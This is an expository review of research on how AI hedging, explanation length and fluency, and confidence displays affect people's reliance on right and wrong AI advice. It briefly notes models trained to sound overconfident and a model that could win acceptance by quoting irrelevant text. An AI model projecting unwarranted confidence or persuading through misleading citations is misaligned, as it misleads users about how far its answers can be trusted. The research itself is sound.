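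The two formats differed in more than grammar, because the instruction always recommended something, whereas the absence of a flag meant that medical help was recommended. The flag may have had less influence because it was less conspicuous. It also stated the one fact the decision was supposed to depend on, the risk of violence, and left participants to draw the conclusion. An equivalent message for a security analyst would be "This account logged in from two countries within an hour" instead of "Escalate this alert".

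GPT-2 is obsolete, but that probably matters little because participants saw only a one-line output. A bigger gap is that more recent experiments on AI wording have focused on certainty and questions, and few have tested this contrast.

### How often models hedge

Designers who want useful hedges cannot rely on a model to supply them. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families on 284 multiple-choice questions in 2023. Unless the models were prompted to express certainty or uncertainty, only about 5% of their answers did so. When prompted, most of the models used confident expressions more often than uncertain ones, and 47% of the answers with confident wording were wrong.

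The researchers then showed 25 people hard trivia questions with only the opening words of an AI's reply. Participants chose to rely on the AI nearly 90% of the time when the opening was confident ("I'm certain it's") or plain ("The answer is"), but only about 10% of the time when it was hedged. They had almost nothing else to go on, so a hedge would usually have a smaller effect. Still, the result suggests that people treat plain statements as confident ones, so the important contrast in practice may be between hedged and unhedged wording, with emphatic phrases adding little.

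Zhou and colleagues traced the models' reluctance to hedge partly to training on human preferences. Base models produced more hedges than confident expressions, but models trained further on human feedback produced fewer. A reward model, which scores answers during such training, gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The human raters' bias against hedges was much milder. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts they preferred and 5.02% of those they rejected.

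AI raters can have the opposite bias. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a dataset in which GPT-4V had rated answers about images. Among pairs of answers with similar lengths, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. A general preference for hedges would not make them informative either.

In later models, hedging is still a weak sign that an answer is wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions, each asked in a complete form and in a form that left out what the question was about. The models hedged in only 24.7% of their wrong answers, compared with 11.1% of their right ones. The wording separated wrong answers from right ones only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.56, meaning that a randomly chosen wrong answer would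 sound less certain than a randomly chosen right one 56% of the time, counting ties as half, where chance is 50%. The researchers had asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a 2025 method by Eikema and colleagues that fine-tunes a model so that its hedges better match its uncertainty. These hedges can still mislead users, because a model can be certain and wrong.

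### Hedges aimed at errors

In a second set of experiments by Zhou and colleagues, participants played 50 rounds of a trivia game, gaining a point for relying on a right answer and losing one for relying on a wrong answer. In one version, every right answer was worded confidently and every wrong one was hedged. Participants made the correct choice 97% of the time, and after about 20 rounds they were following the wording almost perfectly. The researchers had excluded the worst-performing fifth of participants to screen out careless ones, which inflates the 97% figure, but people clearly can learn to use hedges that track errors.

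Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, compared perfectly targeted hedges with hedges that a real system could produce. Their 210 participants judged recorded moves from a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 picks one of 24. GPT-4.1 had picked the right piece in only about 36% of the moves. Most participants could not see the board and had to judge from the AI's message.

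| AI's message | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| With a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| Description, plus hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| Description, plus hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |

With the original messages, participants could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all. Precise descriptions helped because participants could compare the chosen piece with the one they had asked for. Adding hedges to the messages for about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones helped further, and participants then did about as well as a group that could see the board. No deployed system could place hedges this way, because it would have to know which moves were wrong.

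The hedges in the last row used the same wording but appeared when a separate query showed the model's probability spread over many pieces. Of the 42 hedged moves, 29 (69%) were wrong, barely above the 64% for all moves, so the hedges were placed almost at random. Acceptance of right moves fell from 87% to 49% when they were hedged, though there were only 13 such moves. Overall, the differences between this group and the group that saw only descriptions were not statistically significant.

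First-person hedges raised accuracy by nine points in the medical-question experiment, although Poelitz and colleagues summarise it as showing that hedges reduced acceptance without improving accuracy. The two experiments' results may differ because participants with medical questions could search for an answer, while those judging the puzzle could only compare the AI's message with the instruction. A poorly targeted hedge is more likely to help someone who has a good way to check the AI's answer. Poelitz and colleagues also measured what participants said they would do next, and these choices did not affect the game, so people could behave differently in a live setting.

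### Advice posed as a question

A tool could also ask the user a question instead of stating its conclusion. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, tested AI explanations framed as questions on 210 people, who judged whether statements were logically valid. Participants detected logical flaws more accurately when the AI asked questions than when it explained its verdict or gave no feedback.

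In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) found no such benefit for factual claims. Their 98 participants judged 40 claims as true or false, and could request advice and then revise their answers. The advice came in eight styles, including direct statements, step-by-step explanations and Socratic questions, which probe for missing evidence. For the claim that Phil Knight founded the sportswear company ASICS, the Socratic question was "How are Nike and ASICS connected?"

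Direct statements and step-by-step explanations both raised accuracy significantly, but questions did not (p = 0.57). Participants spent 18 seconds longer on each claim with questions than with direct statements. Some complained about being asked questions at all, although questions ranked about as high overall as direct statements.

Each style appeared with its own five claims, so some of the difference could come from the claims. The questions also contained less information. A reader told that Knight co-founded Nike can reject the claim about ASICS, but a reader asked how the two companies are connected learns little unless they already know. In a logic task, the statement itself contains what the reader needs to find the flaw. Questions probably help people who have the information to answer them and mostly delay those who don't. An analyst with the login history open might benefit from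 being asked "Has this employee travelled recently?", but someone deciding from a one-line summary might not.

Microsoft's design guidance page *AI-framed questioning* recommends questions alongside AI output to encourage critical thinking, and cites Danry and colleagues. It also warns that attempts to reduce over-reliance can backfire and need testing with a system's actual users.

### When hedging becomes routine

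Hedging can help users when it is selective, although a common objection is that they will stop noticing it. A hedge on every recommendation is as unhelpful as the same percentage on every recommendation. Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and hedges on 30, including 15 of the wrong ones. Half of the hedged recommendations are wrong, compared with 5 of the 70 others, so the analyst has a reason to treat the two groups differently.

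There is some evidence that readers discount hedges where they are common. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, asked bilingual people whether they would rely on an AI's answer after seeing only its opening words. The same people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers hedge more in ordinary conversation. GPT-4o also hedged more in Japanese when the researchers asked it to express its certainty, and 59% of its expressions in Japanese were weak. Because the study compares two languages with different conventions, it doesn't show that an individual stops noticing a tool's hedges over time.

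Confident wrong answers may also weaken the effect of hedges. In one version of the trivia game by Zhou and colleagues, five of the confident answers in the first 20 rounds were wrong, while every hedged answer was still wrong, as it should have been. Participants relied on hedged answers 9% of the time, compared with 3% in the group that had no feedback. Each group had only 25 people, but the result suggests that people judge a tool's expressions of certainty together.

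The other worry is that hedging drives users away, and users who switch to a more confident tool no longer benefit from the careful one. The drop in willingness to use a search engine that says "I'm not sure" supports this worry. But impersonal hedges caused no such drop, and hedging can even increase trust. Rathi and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues in which 156 people played a word-guessing game with AI help. Moderately uncertain wording produced more trust and satisfaction than very uncertain or very certain wording, regardless of how accurate the AI was. That makes moderate hedging attractive to a company that wants to keep its users, but trust is not better calibrated if it rises whether or not the AI is accurate.

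People may also respond differently to a hedge that gives a reason. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a review of research on health messages, describes a study where students read news articles about cancer research. When the scientists who did the research acknowledged its limitations, students rated them as more trustworthy and no less expert. These scientists named specific weaknesses, such as a small sample, whereas "I'm not sure" gives the reader nothing to examine. An AI tool could tell an analyst that it has no record of the employee's travel, which the analyst could then check.

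None of these experiments lasted long enough to show the effects of months of hedging. Participants in the medical experiment saw four hedges in about 20 minutes, but an analyst could see that many within minutes.

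## The length and fluency of explanations, and whether users can check them

A hedge takes up only a few words of an AI's message, and most of the rest is usually explanation. Researchers have two accounts of how that explanation affects the reader.

On the first account, an explanation is evidence. If a tool recommends dismissing a login from Portugal because the employee filed a travel request, the analyst can look for the request and catch the mistake if there isn't one. Explanations should then raise a, the share of right outputs that people accept, and lower b, the share of wrong outputs that they accept.

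The second account is that people take an explanation as a sign of competence. When a tool gives reasons, they accept more of its outputs, both right and wrong, and the content of the reasons hardly matters. Each account could be true of different explanations, or of different readers of the same explanation.

### Origins of the dispute

Social psychologists had found that people are more likely to grant a request that comes with a reason, even when the reason conveys no information. Eiband and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in software by giving 30 people a prototype nutrition app whose recommendations came with a real explanation, no explanation, or an empty "placebic" explanation. The empty explanations produced levels of trust similar to the real ones. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a difference, and it measured trust rather than reliance.

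In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in earlier studies that seemed to support the first account. Explanations had raised people's accuracy in tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, but the AI alone would have done better. In one study, people scored 51.1% unaided, the AI 87.0%, and the two together 74.6%. When an AI is that much more accurate than its users, anything that makes them accept more of its advice will raise their accuracy, even an explanation with no useful content.

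Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Across their experiments, 1,626 people judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In every condition, people and the AI together were more accurate than either alone. But adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over just showing the AI's confidence. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

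In a pilot study with 150 people, over-reliance rose less when the AI highlighted the words that supported the opposite verdict as well as those that supported its own, so this may be a partial remedy. However, a version that explained the alternative only when the AI had low confidence did not significantly improve accuracy in the main experiments.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against what they stand to gain. In five experiments, 731 people tried to find the way out of mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance only when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to follow. Paying people more for accuracy also reduced over-reliance. If these results generalise, many earlier studies found no benefit because checking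 their explanations took about as much effort as doing the task.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest synthesis of this research, combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two performed better alone (a standardised difference of −0.23). Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly changed this difference.

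This is good evidence against a general benefit, but weak evidence about which account is right. If explanations raise a and b together, accuracy may barely move, as in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. Explanations that help in some tasks and hurt in others would also average out to no effect. Most of the experiments also predate current language models, whose explanations are longer and more fluent than highlighted words or bar charts.

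### Longer explanations and confidence

A language model can write a long explanation as easily as a short one, whether or not its answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how an explanation's length affects people's confidence in the answer. The 301 participants saw questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 (2022) or PaLM 2 (2023), and others saw trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o (2024).

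The researchers also calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Participants never saw these probabilities, but the researchers used them to compare participants' confidence with the model's in two ways.

The calibration gap uses expected calibration error (ECE), which is the difference between average confidence and accuracy within each band of stated confidence, averaged across bands with more weight given to those containing more judgements. The discrimination gap uses the AUC (called AUROC in the discussion of hedges), which is the chance that a random right answer received higher confidence than a random wrong one.

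calibration gap = ECE of people − ECE of model

discrimination gap = AUC of model − AUC of people

The first experiment used the models' ordinary explanations. People's calibration error was much larger than the models', mostly because people were overconfident in the answers. People were also only slightly better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

| Model | AUC of model's confidence | AUC of people's confidence | Discrimination gap |
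|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.162 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.781 | 0.592 | 0.189 |

The choice of questions may partly explain the overconfidence. The researchers chose them to cover all levels of model confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. People who had mostly asked chatbots easier questions might reasonably have expected higher accuracy. That would not explain why they were poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

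In the second experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations that varied in the model's stated certainty ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and in length (long reasons, short reasons or none). For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while messages without reasons had about 9. Across participants, each question appeared about equally often in all nine versions, so question difficulty could not account for differences between versions.

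Less certain wording lowered people's confidence, much as in the hedging experiments. People were also more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with no explanation. Steyvers and colleagues report the strength of the evidence for these length differences as Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. The factor was 25 for long versus short explanations and above 100 for short explanations versus none.

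Long explanations did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the data fitted "no difference" about four times better than a difference. This is probably the clearest evidence for the second account, since reasons raised confidence without improving discrimination. But most participants knew little about the exam subjects and could not check a claim about momentum, for example. People who knew the subject might have benefited more from the longer text.

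Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at judgements where the explanation's wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "not sure" wording for a low-confidence answer or "sure" wording for a high-confidence one. The gaps between people and models in calibration and discrimination were both narrower than in the first experiment for all three models. The Bayes factors for the narrowing in discrimination were above 100 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and 6.48 for PaLM 2. People's calibration error generally remained higher than the models'.

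This was a simulation from existing data, and no participant used a tool whose wording was consistently matched. People who learned that "I'm sure" was reliable might have responded to it more strongly.

Matching the wording also did not increase the number of exam questions that people answered correctly. Across the exam experiments, when people chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could sometimes tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know a better one. A security analyst is in a better position because they can ask a colleague to investigate a doubtful recommendation.

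Steyvers and colleagues hypothesize that training may push models towards explanations that are too convincing. They note that people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations, and that developers train models on such preferences.

### Visual puzzles and verbal logic

Some explanations do help people correct an AI's errors, and the type of task seems to matter. *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared visual puzzles with LSAT questions like those Bansal and colleagues had used.

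The study began with 27 people solving puzzles in which one panel is missing from a three-by-three grid of shapes. Participants first answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a paragraph by Claude 3.7 or a heatmap of the parts of the puzzle that had influenced the AI. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, measured on a five-point scale, went from 3.66 to 3.61 after the AI's answer, then rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

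In the next two studies, separate groups of 20 people each received a different kind of help. Each person answered ten questions, and the AI was right on six of them. Cohen and colleagues counted how often people accepted the AI's answer when it was right and how often they chose the right option when it was wrong.

| Task | Help given with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Recovery from errors | Accuracy |
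|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT questions | None | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT questions | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT questions | Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT questions | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

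On the visual puzzles, people who saw only the AI's answer scored 53.5%, so explanations made little difference to accuracy. On the LSAT questions, people who saw the language model's explanations accepted more of the AI's right answers and also corrected more of its wrong ones. The second account alone cannot explain both effects. These explanations were the only form of help that raised people's accuracy above the AI's own 60%.

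Cohen and colleagues attribute the contrast to the form of the task. Readers have to translate a description of a visual pattern back into shapes, which takes effort and memory, but a verbal argument is already in the same form as the LSAT question. This explanation is plausible, though the study's design doesn't rule out others.

The groups did not all see the same visual puzzles. To hold AI accuracy at 60%, the researchers picked ten puzzles for each group based on which ones its AI got right and wrong. The explanation group saw answers from Claude 3.7, and the probability group saw answers from a different model, DCNet. The explanation group recovered from the AI's errors in 13 of 80 attempts and the probability group in 30 of 80, but DCNet's errors may simply have been easier to spot. A list of probabilities also shows which option the model ranked second, which is a useful hint when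 its first choice is wrong.

The researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two about every LSAT answer option, including the ones it did not choose, so participants who doubted the AI's answer could also read reasons bearing on the alternatives. Much of the benefit might therefore come from covering all the options, as the pilot by Bansal and colleagues hinted, rather than from fluent prose. The 24-point gain among 20 people seems to need replication, because the larger LSAT experiment by Bansal and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations over showing the AI's confidence alone.

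The paper's claims have become more modest. The first version's subtitle refers to explanations that "fail to improve" team performance, although its LSAT study found a large improvement. Its abstract also described the advantage of probabilities in accuracy and recovery as significant. The August 2026 revision gives p = .055 for the difference in recovery between explanations and probabilities on the visual puzzles, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

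The first version also tested a policy that automatically accepted the AI's answer when its lead over the second option was large, and otherwise used the person's answer. This policy scored 69.5%, and the first version treated it as a separate group in the statistics. The revision presents it only as a benchmark, because the policy reuses the answers of the 20 people who saw probabilities.

Another claim from the first version was that ratings of trust and clarity predict performance poorly. This fits the first study but not the other two, where the form of help that produced the best accuracy also received the highest ratings.

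### Readers who skim

An explanation can't serve as evidence if users don't read it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) came across this problem by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, which used the task described earlier of predicting whether university students will graduate or drop out. To screen out careless participants, they hid inside one of the AI's explanations an instruction to choose the wrong option. Of the people who passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it.

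These participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases. They took only about half as long when the AI agreed with their first answer as when it disagreed. But they were not careless about the task as a whole. Their final answers were right 72.3% of the time, up from 65.5% before they saw the AI's advice, and those who decided in under two seconds were no less accurate than those who took longer.

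The hidden instruction appeared in the easiest case of the set, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, so the 87% figure probably overstates how often people skim when something is at stake. But when an analyst and a tool agree, they can both be making the same mistake, and people seem least likely to read the explanation in that situation.

The format of an explanation changed how people responded even when its content stayed the same. Spillner and colleagues used highlighted data, a bar chart or text to show people how much each fact about a student had counted towards the AI's prediction. People spent about 1.9 times as long on highlighted data as on advice without an explanation, 3.2 times as long on bar charts and 4.0 times as long on text. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, the odds that they switched were 4.9 times as high with bar charts as with no explanation,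 and 6.5 times as high with text.

People did not judge especially well when to switch to the AI's answer. With text explanations, those without experience of AI switched in 76.7% of cases when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. Those with experience switched in 51.1% and 36.9% of cases, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones but still passed up many right ones.

These comparisons are rough. The confidence interval for text runs from about 2 to 22, and the subgroup figures come from a descriptive analysis. The researchers also collected the data in two rounds, using a scripted AI for highlighting and plain advice in the first and a real classifier for text and bar charts in the second. The two systems may have erred on different students, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

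### Explanations that lend weight to errors

People who look at an explanation may still miss a visible contradiction. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate six job applicants with the help of an algorithm's suitability scores. Three scores were accurate, and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how features such as grades and English skills affected each score.

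For the inaccurate scores, the researchers also distorted the bars in the charts, expecting people to notice that they didn't match the CV. One chart showed the final grade as a strong negative and English skills as a negative, although the CV on the same page listed an above-average grade and fluent English.

The charts had the opposite effect. People stayed closer to the inaccurate scores when they had seen a chart (p = .003), with no measurable difference for the accurate scores. Participants with charts rated their understanding of the algorithm higher (3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.58) but did not report more trust in it.

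The effect is small, with a correlation of −0.17 between seeing a chart and moving away from a wrong score. It also comes from an exploratory analysis, not a test of the researchers' main hypotheses, although their registered plan mentioned that explanations might persuade. The paper gives p < .001 for the key interaction, but the reported F statistic of 7.40 corresponds to about .007. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the first account, because participants could so easily reach the evidence against the wrong scores.

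Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, propose that explanations both discourage and encourage people to follow wrong advice. Their 200 participants judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, with advice that was right half the time. About half of the participants saw which features had influenced the advice. In a statistical model of answers to a later questionnaire, finding the AI transparent was directly associated with following less wrong advice (a coefficient of −0.255). It was also indirectly associated with following more wrong advice (+0.428), through more trust in the AI's competence and holding the AI responsible for the outcome. The net association between finding the AI transparent and following wrong advice was +0.173.

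The experiment randomised only the explanations, so people who often followed the AI may have called it competent afterwards to justify doing so. In the randomised comparison, seeing explanations correlated only weakly with abandoning right answers for wrong advice (0.105) and with correcting wrong answers (0.039). In a sample of 200, neither correlation differs reliably from zero.

### Citing specific evidence

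The features that make an explanation convincing often differ from those that show the AI is right. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with 16 AI systems, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On each question analysed here, a team gave its own answer, saw answers, confidence scores and explanations from two systems, and then chose a final answer.

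The researchers measured 57 features of the explanations and tested how well each predicted whether the AI was right and whether the players chose its answer. A language model's rating of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question predicted correctness 76% of the time, and its rating of the reasoning's coherence did so 72% of the time. More superficial features, such as quotations (70%) and overlapping words (63%), predicted the players' choices. Reliance on specific evidence was the only feature that ranked among the best predictors of both correctness and the players' choices.

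Explanations that cited particular clues from the question also helped players give up wrong answers 12% more often. In one match, one system agreed with the players' answer at 95% confidence, while the other gave a different answer at 80%. The players switched to the second system's answer, which was correct, because one of them trusted its citation more.

A citation shows the reader where to look, which fits the first account. But Gor and colleagues did not assign explanations at random, and questions with clear clues may lead to both better citations and easier decisions. Players named explanations as their reason for revising an answer in only 4.4% of the decisions that the researchers coded, compared with 54.8% for agreement between the AI systems. And if users trust answers with quotations whether or not the quotations support them, a model could get its answers accepted by quoting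 irrelevant text.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

The argument by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggests a more exact hypothesis, that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking them costs less than solving the problem. In a simplified form, a check is worth making when

(1 − p) × d × L > c

where p is the AI's accuracy, d is the chance that the check catches and corrects an error, L is the cost of accepting a wrong output, and c is the cost of the check. An explanation should help most when it brings c below the left-hand side and solving the problem from scratch would have cost more than that.

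Suppose a security tool is wrong in 5% of its recommendations, accepting an error adds 600 minutes of work on average, and a check catches half the errors. A check then saves an average of 15 minutes, so it is worth doing only if it takes less time than that. The analyst should look up a travel request if that takes one minute, but should not spend half an hour reconstructing the employee's movements. The tool's explanation tells the analyst to look for the travel request. Without it, the analyst might have had to choose between the half-hour check and trusting the tool.

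Only the maze experiments deliberately varied how much effort checking takes. For the other tasks, readers have to estimate that effort from the descriptions, and they could choose estimates that fit the hypothesis.

| Task | Solving it unaided | Checking the explanation | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mazes | Slow | Quick, if the explanation is simple | Less over-reliance |
| LSAT questions, every option explained | Hard | Easier | More recovery from errors |
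| Visual puzzles | Hard | Also hard, because the reader must turn words into shapes | Little change in accuracy |
| Exam questions | Hard without expertise | Also hard without expertise | More confidence with length, no better discrimination |
| Beer and book reviews | Easy | About as much work as reading the review | More over-reliance |
| Job applicants | Moderate | Quick, with the CV on the same page | Ratings closer to wrong scores |

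The first five rows fit, and the puzzle game described earlier does too. In that game, precise descriptions that participants could easily check reduced over-reliance and hardly changed under-reliance.

The job applicant results do not fit this pattern, because checking was easy and people still followed the wrong scores more closely. They may have made an even easier check, comparing the low score only with the distorted bars, which agreed with it, and so found nothing wrong. Language models make this problem worse because a fluent explanation nearly always agrees with its own conclusion. A useful check has to compare the output with something the AI did not produce, such as a CV, a login record or the reader's own knowledge.

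Making an explanation easy to check therefore seems to help but not to be enough, because people also need a reason to look. They read less when the AI agrees with them, and they gain little from checking when the stakes are low. A proper test would show analysts the same sentence about a travel request with and without the request beside it, for both right and wrong recommendations, and record whether they opened the request.

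When an AI is more accurate, its explanations also have to be quicker to check for checking to be worthwhile. If the security tool erred once in 1,000 recommendations instead of once in 20, a check that catches half its errors would be worth only 18 seconds of the user's time, so even the one-minute search for a travel request would take too long.

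## Confidence shown as a number, a word or a track record

An analyst who cannot check every recommendation might still check the doubtful ones, and a confidence display is useful if it directs the analyst to them. Suppose the security tool errs once in 1,000 recommendations, but half of its errors fall among the 1% to which it assigns the lowest confidence. One in 20 of those recommendations is wrong, so a check that catches half the errors is again worth 15 minutes. For the other 99%, the same check is worth about 9 seconds.

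Designers can show the same estimate in several forms. Each example below expresses an 80% chance that a login is harmless, except the highlighting, which marks what is uncertain.

| Format | Example | What it keeps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "80% confident" | The exact value | What the 80% is a share of |
| Natural frequency | "Right in 8 of 10 similar cases" | The value, and a group of cases it refers to | Differences smaller than one in ten |
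| Verbal label | "Likely harmless" | The rough order, from doubtful to sure | The value |
| Coloured band | A green bar | The rough order, visible at a glance | The value |
| Highlighting | "Employee is *probably travelling*" | The location of the doubt | The chance that the whole answer is right |
| Track record | "Right on 80 of 100 similar logins" | Past results, and how many there are | Anything unusual about this login |

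"Right in 8 of 10 similar cases" may be the model's own probability expressed as a frequency, or it may be a track record counted from real outcomes. If it is a track record, ten cases are too few to estimate accuracy precisely. Eight successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%, while 80 in 100 narrow the range to about 71% to 87%.

In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and HHAI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus and colleagues shaded all of an AI's possible answers, with darker hues for likelier ones, so users could see the second most likely answer as well as the top one.

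### How people read words and labels

Words leave much of the interpretation to the reader. In 1951, American intelligence officers agreed to call an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, one of the officers, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Published definitions of probability words only partly prevent misinterpretation. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for a chance of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. In a 2014 study, David Budescu and colleagues found that readers in 24 countries interpreted such phrases as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their interpretations were closer to the definitions when the numerical range appeared beside the phrase.

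Percentages are open to interpretation too. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) point out in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* that one research team treated 75% as high confidence and another treated it as medium. Partly for this reason, Fregosi and colleagues chose the labels "high", "medium" and "low". But a designer who uses labels still has to choose a cut-off for what counts as high.

The study's 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. On eight puzzles, right advice was labelled high-confidence and wrong advice low-confidence. On seven the labels were reversed, and on five the label was "medium". Accuracy rose by 20 points between the first and final answers when the labels fitted the advice, but by only 2 points when they were reversed. When people's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they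 mostly took the advice if it was labelled high-confidence and mostly rejected it if it was labelled low-confidence.

So people do act on labels, whether that helps or hurts their decisions. The size of the effect is less certain because each label always appeared with the same puzzles, some of which may have been easier to correct than others. The study also had no group that saw puzzles without labels, and none that saw percentages instead.

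The format in which a language model reports its confidence can change the estimate itself. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in scenarios where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words and in 80% when it had to choose a number. A designer who asks such a model for a score because scores seem more precise may get less information.

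### Better-calibrated trust without better decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, ran the experiment that most later work on confidence displays starts from. They asked 72 people recruited online to judge whether individuals in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered each of 40 questions alone, then chose between their own answer and that of a machine-learning classifier. Half of them also saw how many times out of 10 the model was correct "on individuals similar to this one". The figure was the model's own probability, rounded, and the researchers had checked that it matched the model's accuracy. (Rounding turns 96% into "10 times out of 10", which overstates it.)

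Without the confidence figure, people used the AI's answer about equally often whatever its confidence. With the figure, they used it more when confidence was above 80%, but there was little difference below that. The pattern was statistically significant (p < .001) and held even for participants who had to decide whether to delegate without seeing the AI's answer. Trust was better calibrated case by case with the figure, but final accuracy did not measurably improve.

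Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how little the participants could add. Participants were right on 65% of the questions, compared with 75% for the AI, and were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence. When the AI's confidence was low, the question was usually hard for people too, so falling back on their own answer did not help. When its confidence was very high, they mostly agreed with it already.

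If people's own answers are never more likely to be right than the AI's, even a perfectly calibrated confidence figure cannot improve on accepting every AI answer. The experiment also had only 36 people on each side of the comparison, so it could have missed a modest gain.

### The system's record on similar cases

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang et al., 2026) recommends that clinical tools show how well they performed on earlier cases similar to the current one. It reports that, in a study with 272 participants, showing the system's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but showing its record on similar cases did, especially when the AI was confident and wrong.

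The original study, *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), tested members of the general public, not clinicians. Participants judged whether Californians in a 2018 survey earned more than $80,000, and learned after each decision whether they were right. The AI was right on 80% of the 40 main questions. One group had no AI, and a second saw only the AI's prediction. The other three groups saw the prediction with either a statement that the AI was 80% accurate, a confidence score, or the AI's accuracy for similar individuals.

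The researchers defined "similar" by training a second model, a decision tree, on the first model's mistakes. The tree sorted people into groups by their characteristics, and the display showed the AI's accuracy both within the relevant group and overall.

The researchers chose the AI's errors so that half came with low confidence figures, which warned users, and half with misleadingly high ones. The table shows the odds of users accepting each kind of prediction, relative to the odds for people who saw only the prediction.

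| Display | User accuracy | Right predictions | Errors with a low figure | Errors with a high figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Prediction alone | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.31 |
| Confidence score | 82.5% | 2.06 | 0.61 | 2.79 |
| Accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 2.23 | 0.55 | 1.88 |

Stating the overall accuracy raised acceptance by about the same factor in every column, as one would expect from a figure that is the same for every prediction, though the estimates for errors are uncertain. The confidence score and the record on similar cases helped people accept more correct predictions and fewer of the errors that carried a warning.

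Both the confidence score and the record on similar cases also made people more likely to accept the AI's confident errors. The record did less harm than the score, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data therefore do not support the claim that the record was especially valuable when the AI was confidently wrong. At most, it may have been less harmful than the score. Overall accuracy was at least as high with the score as with the record.

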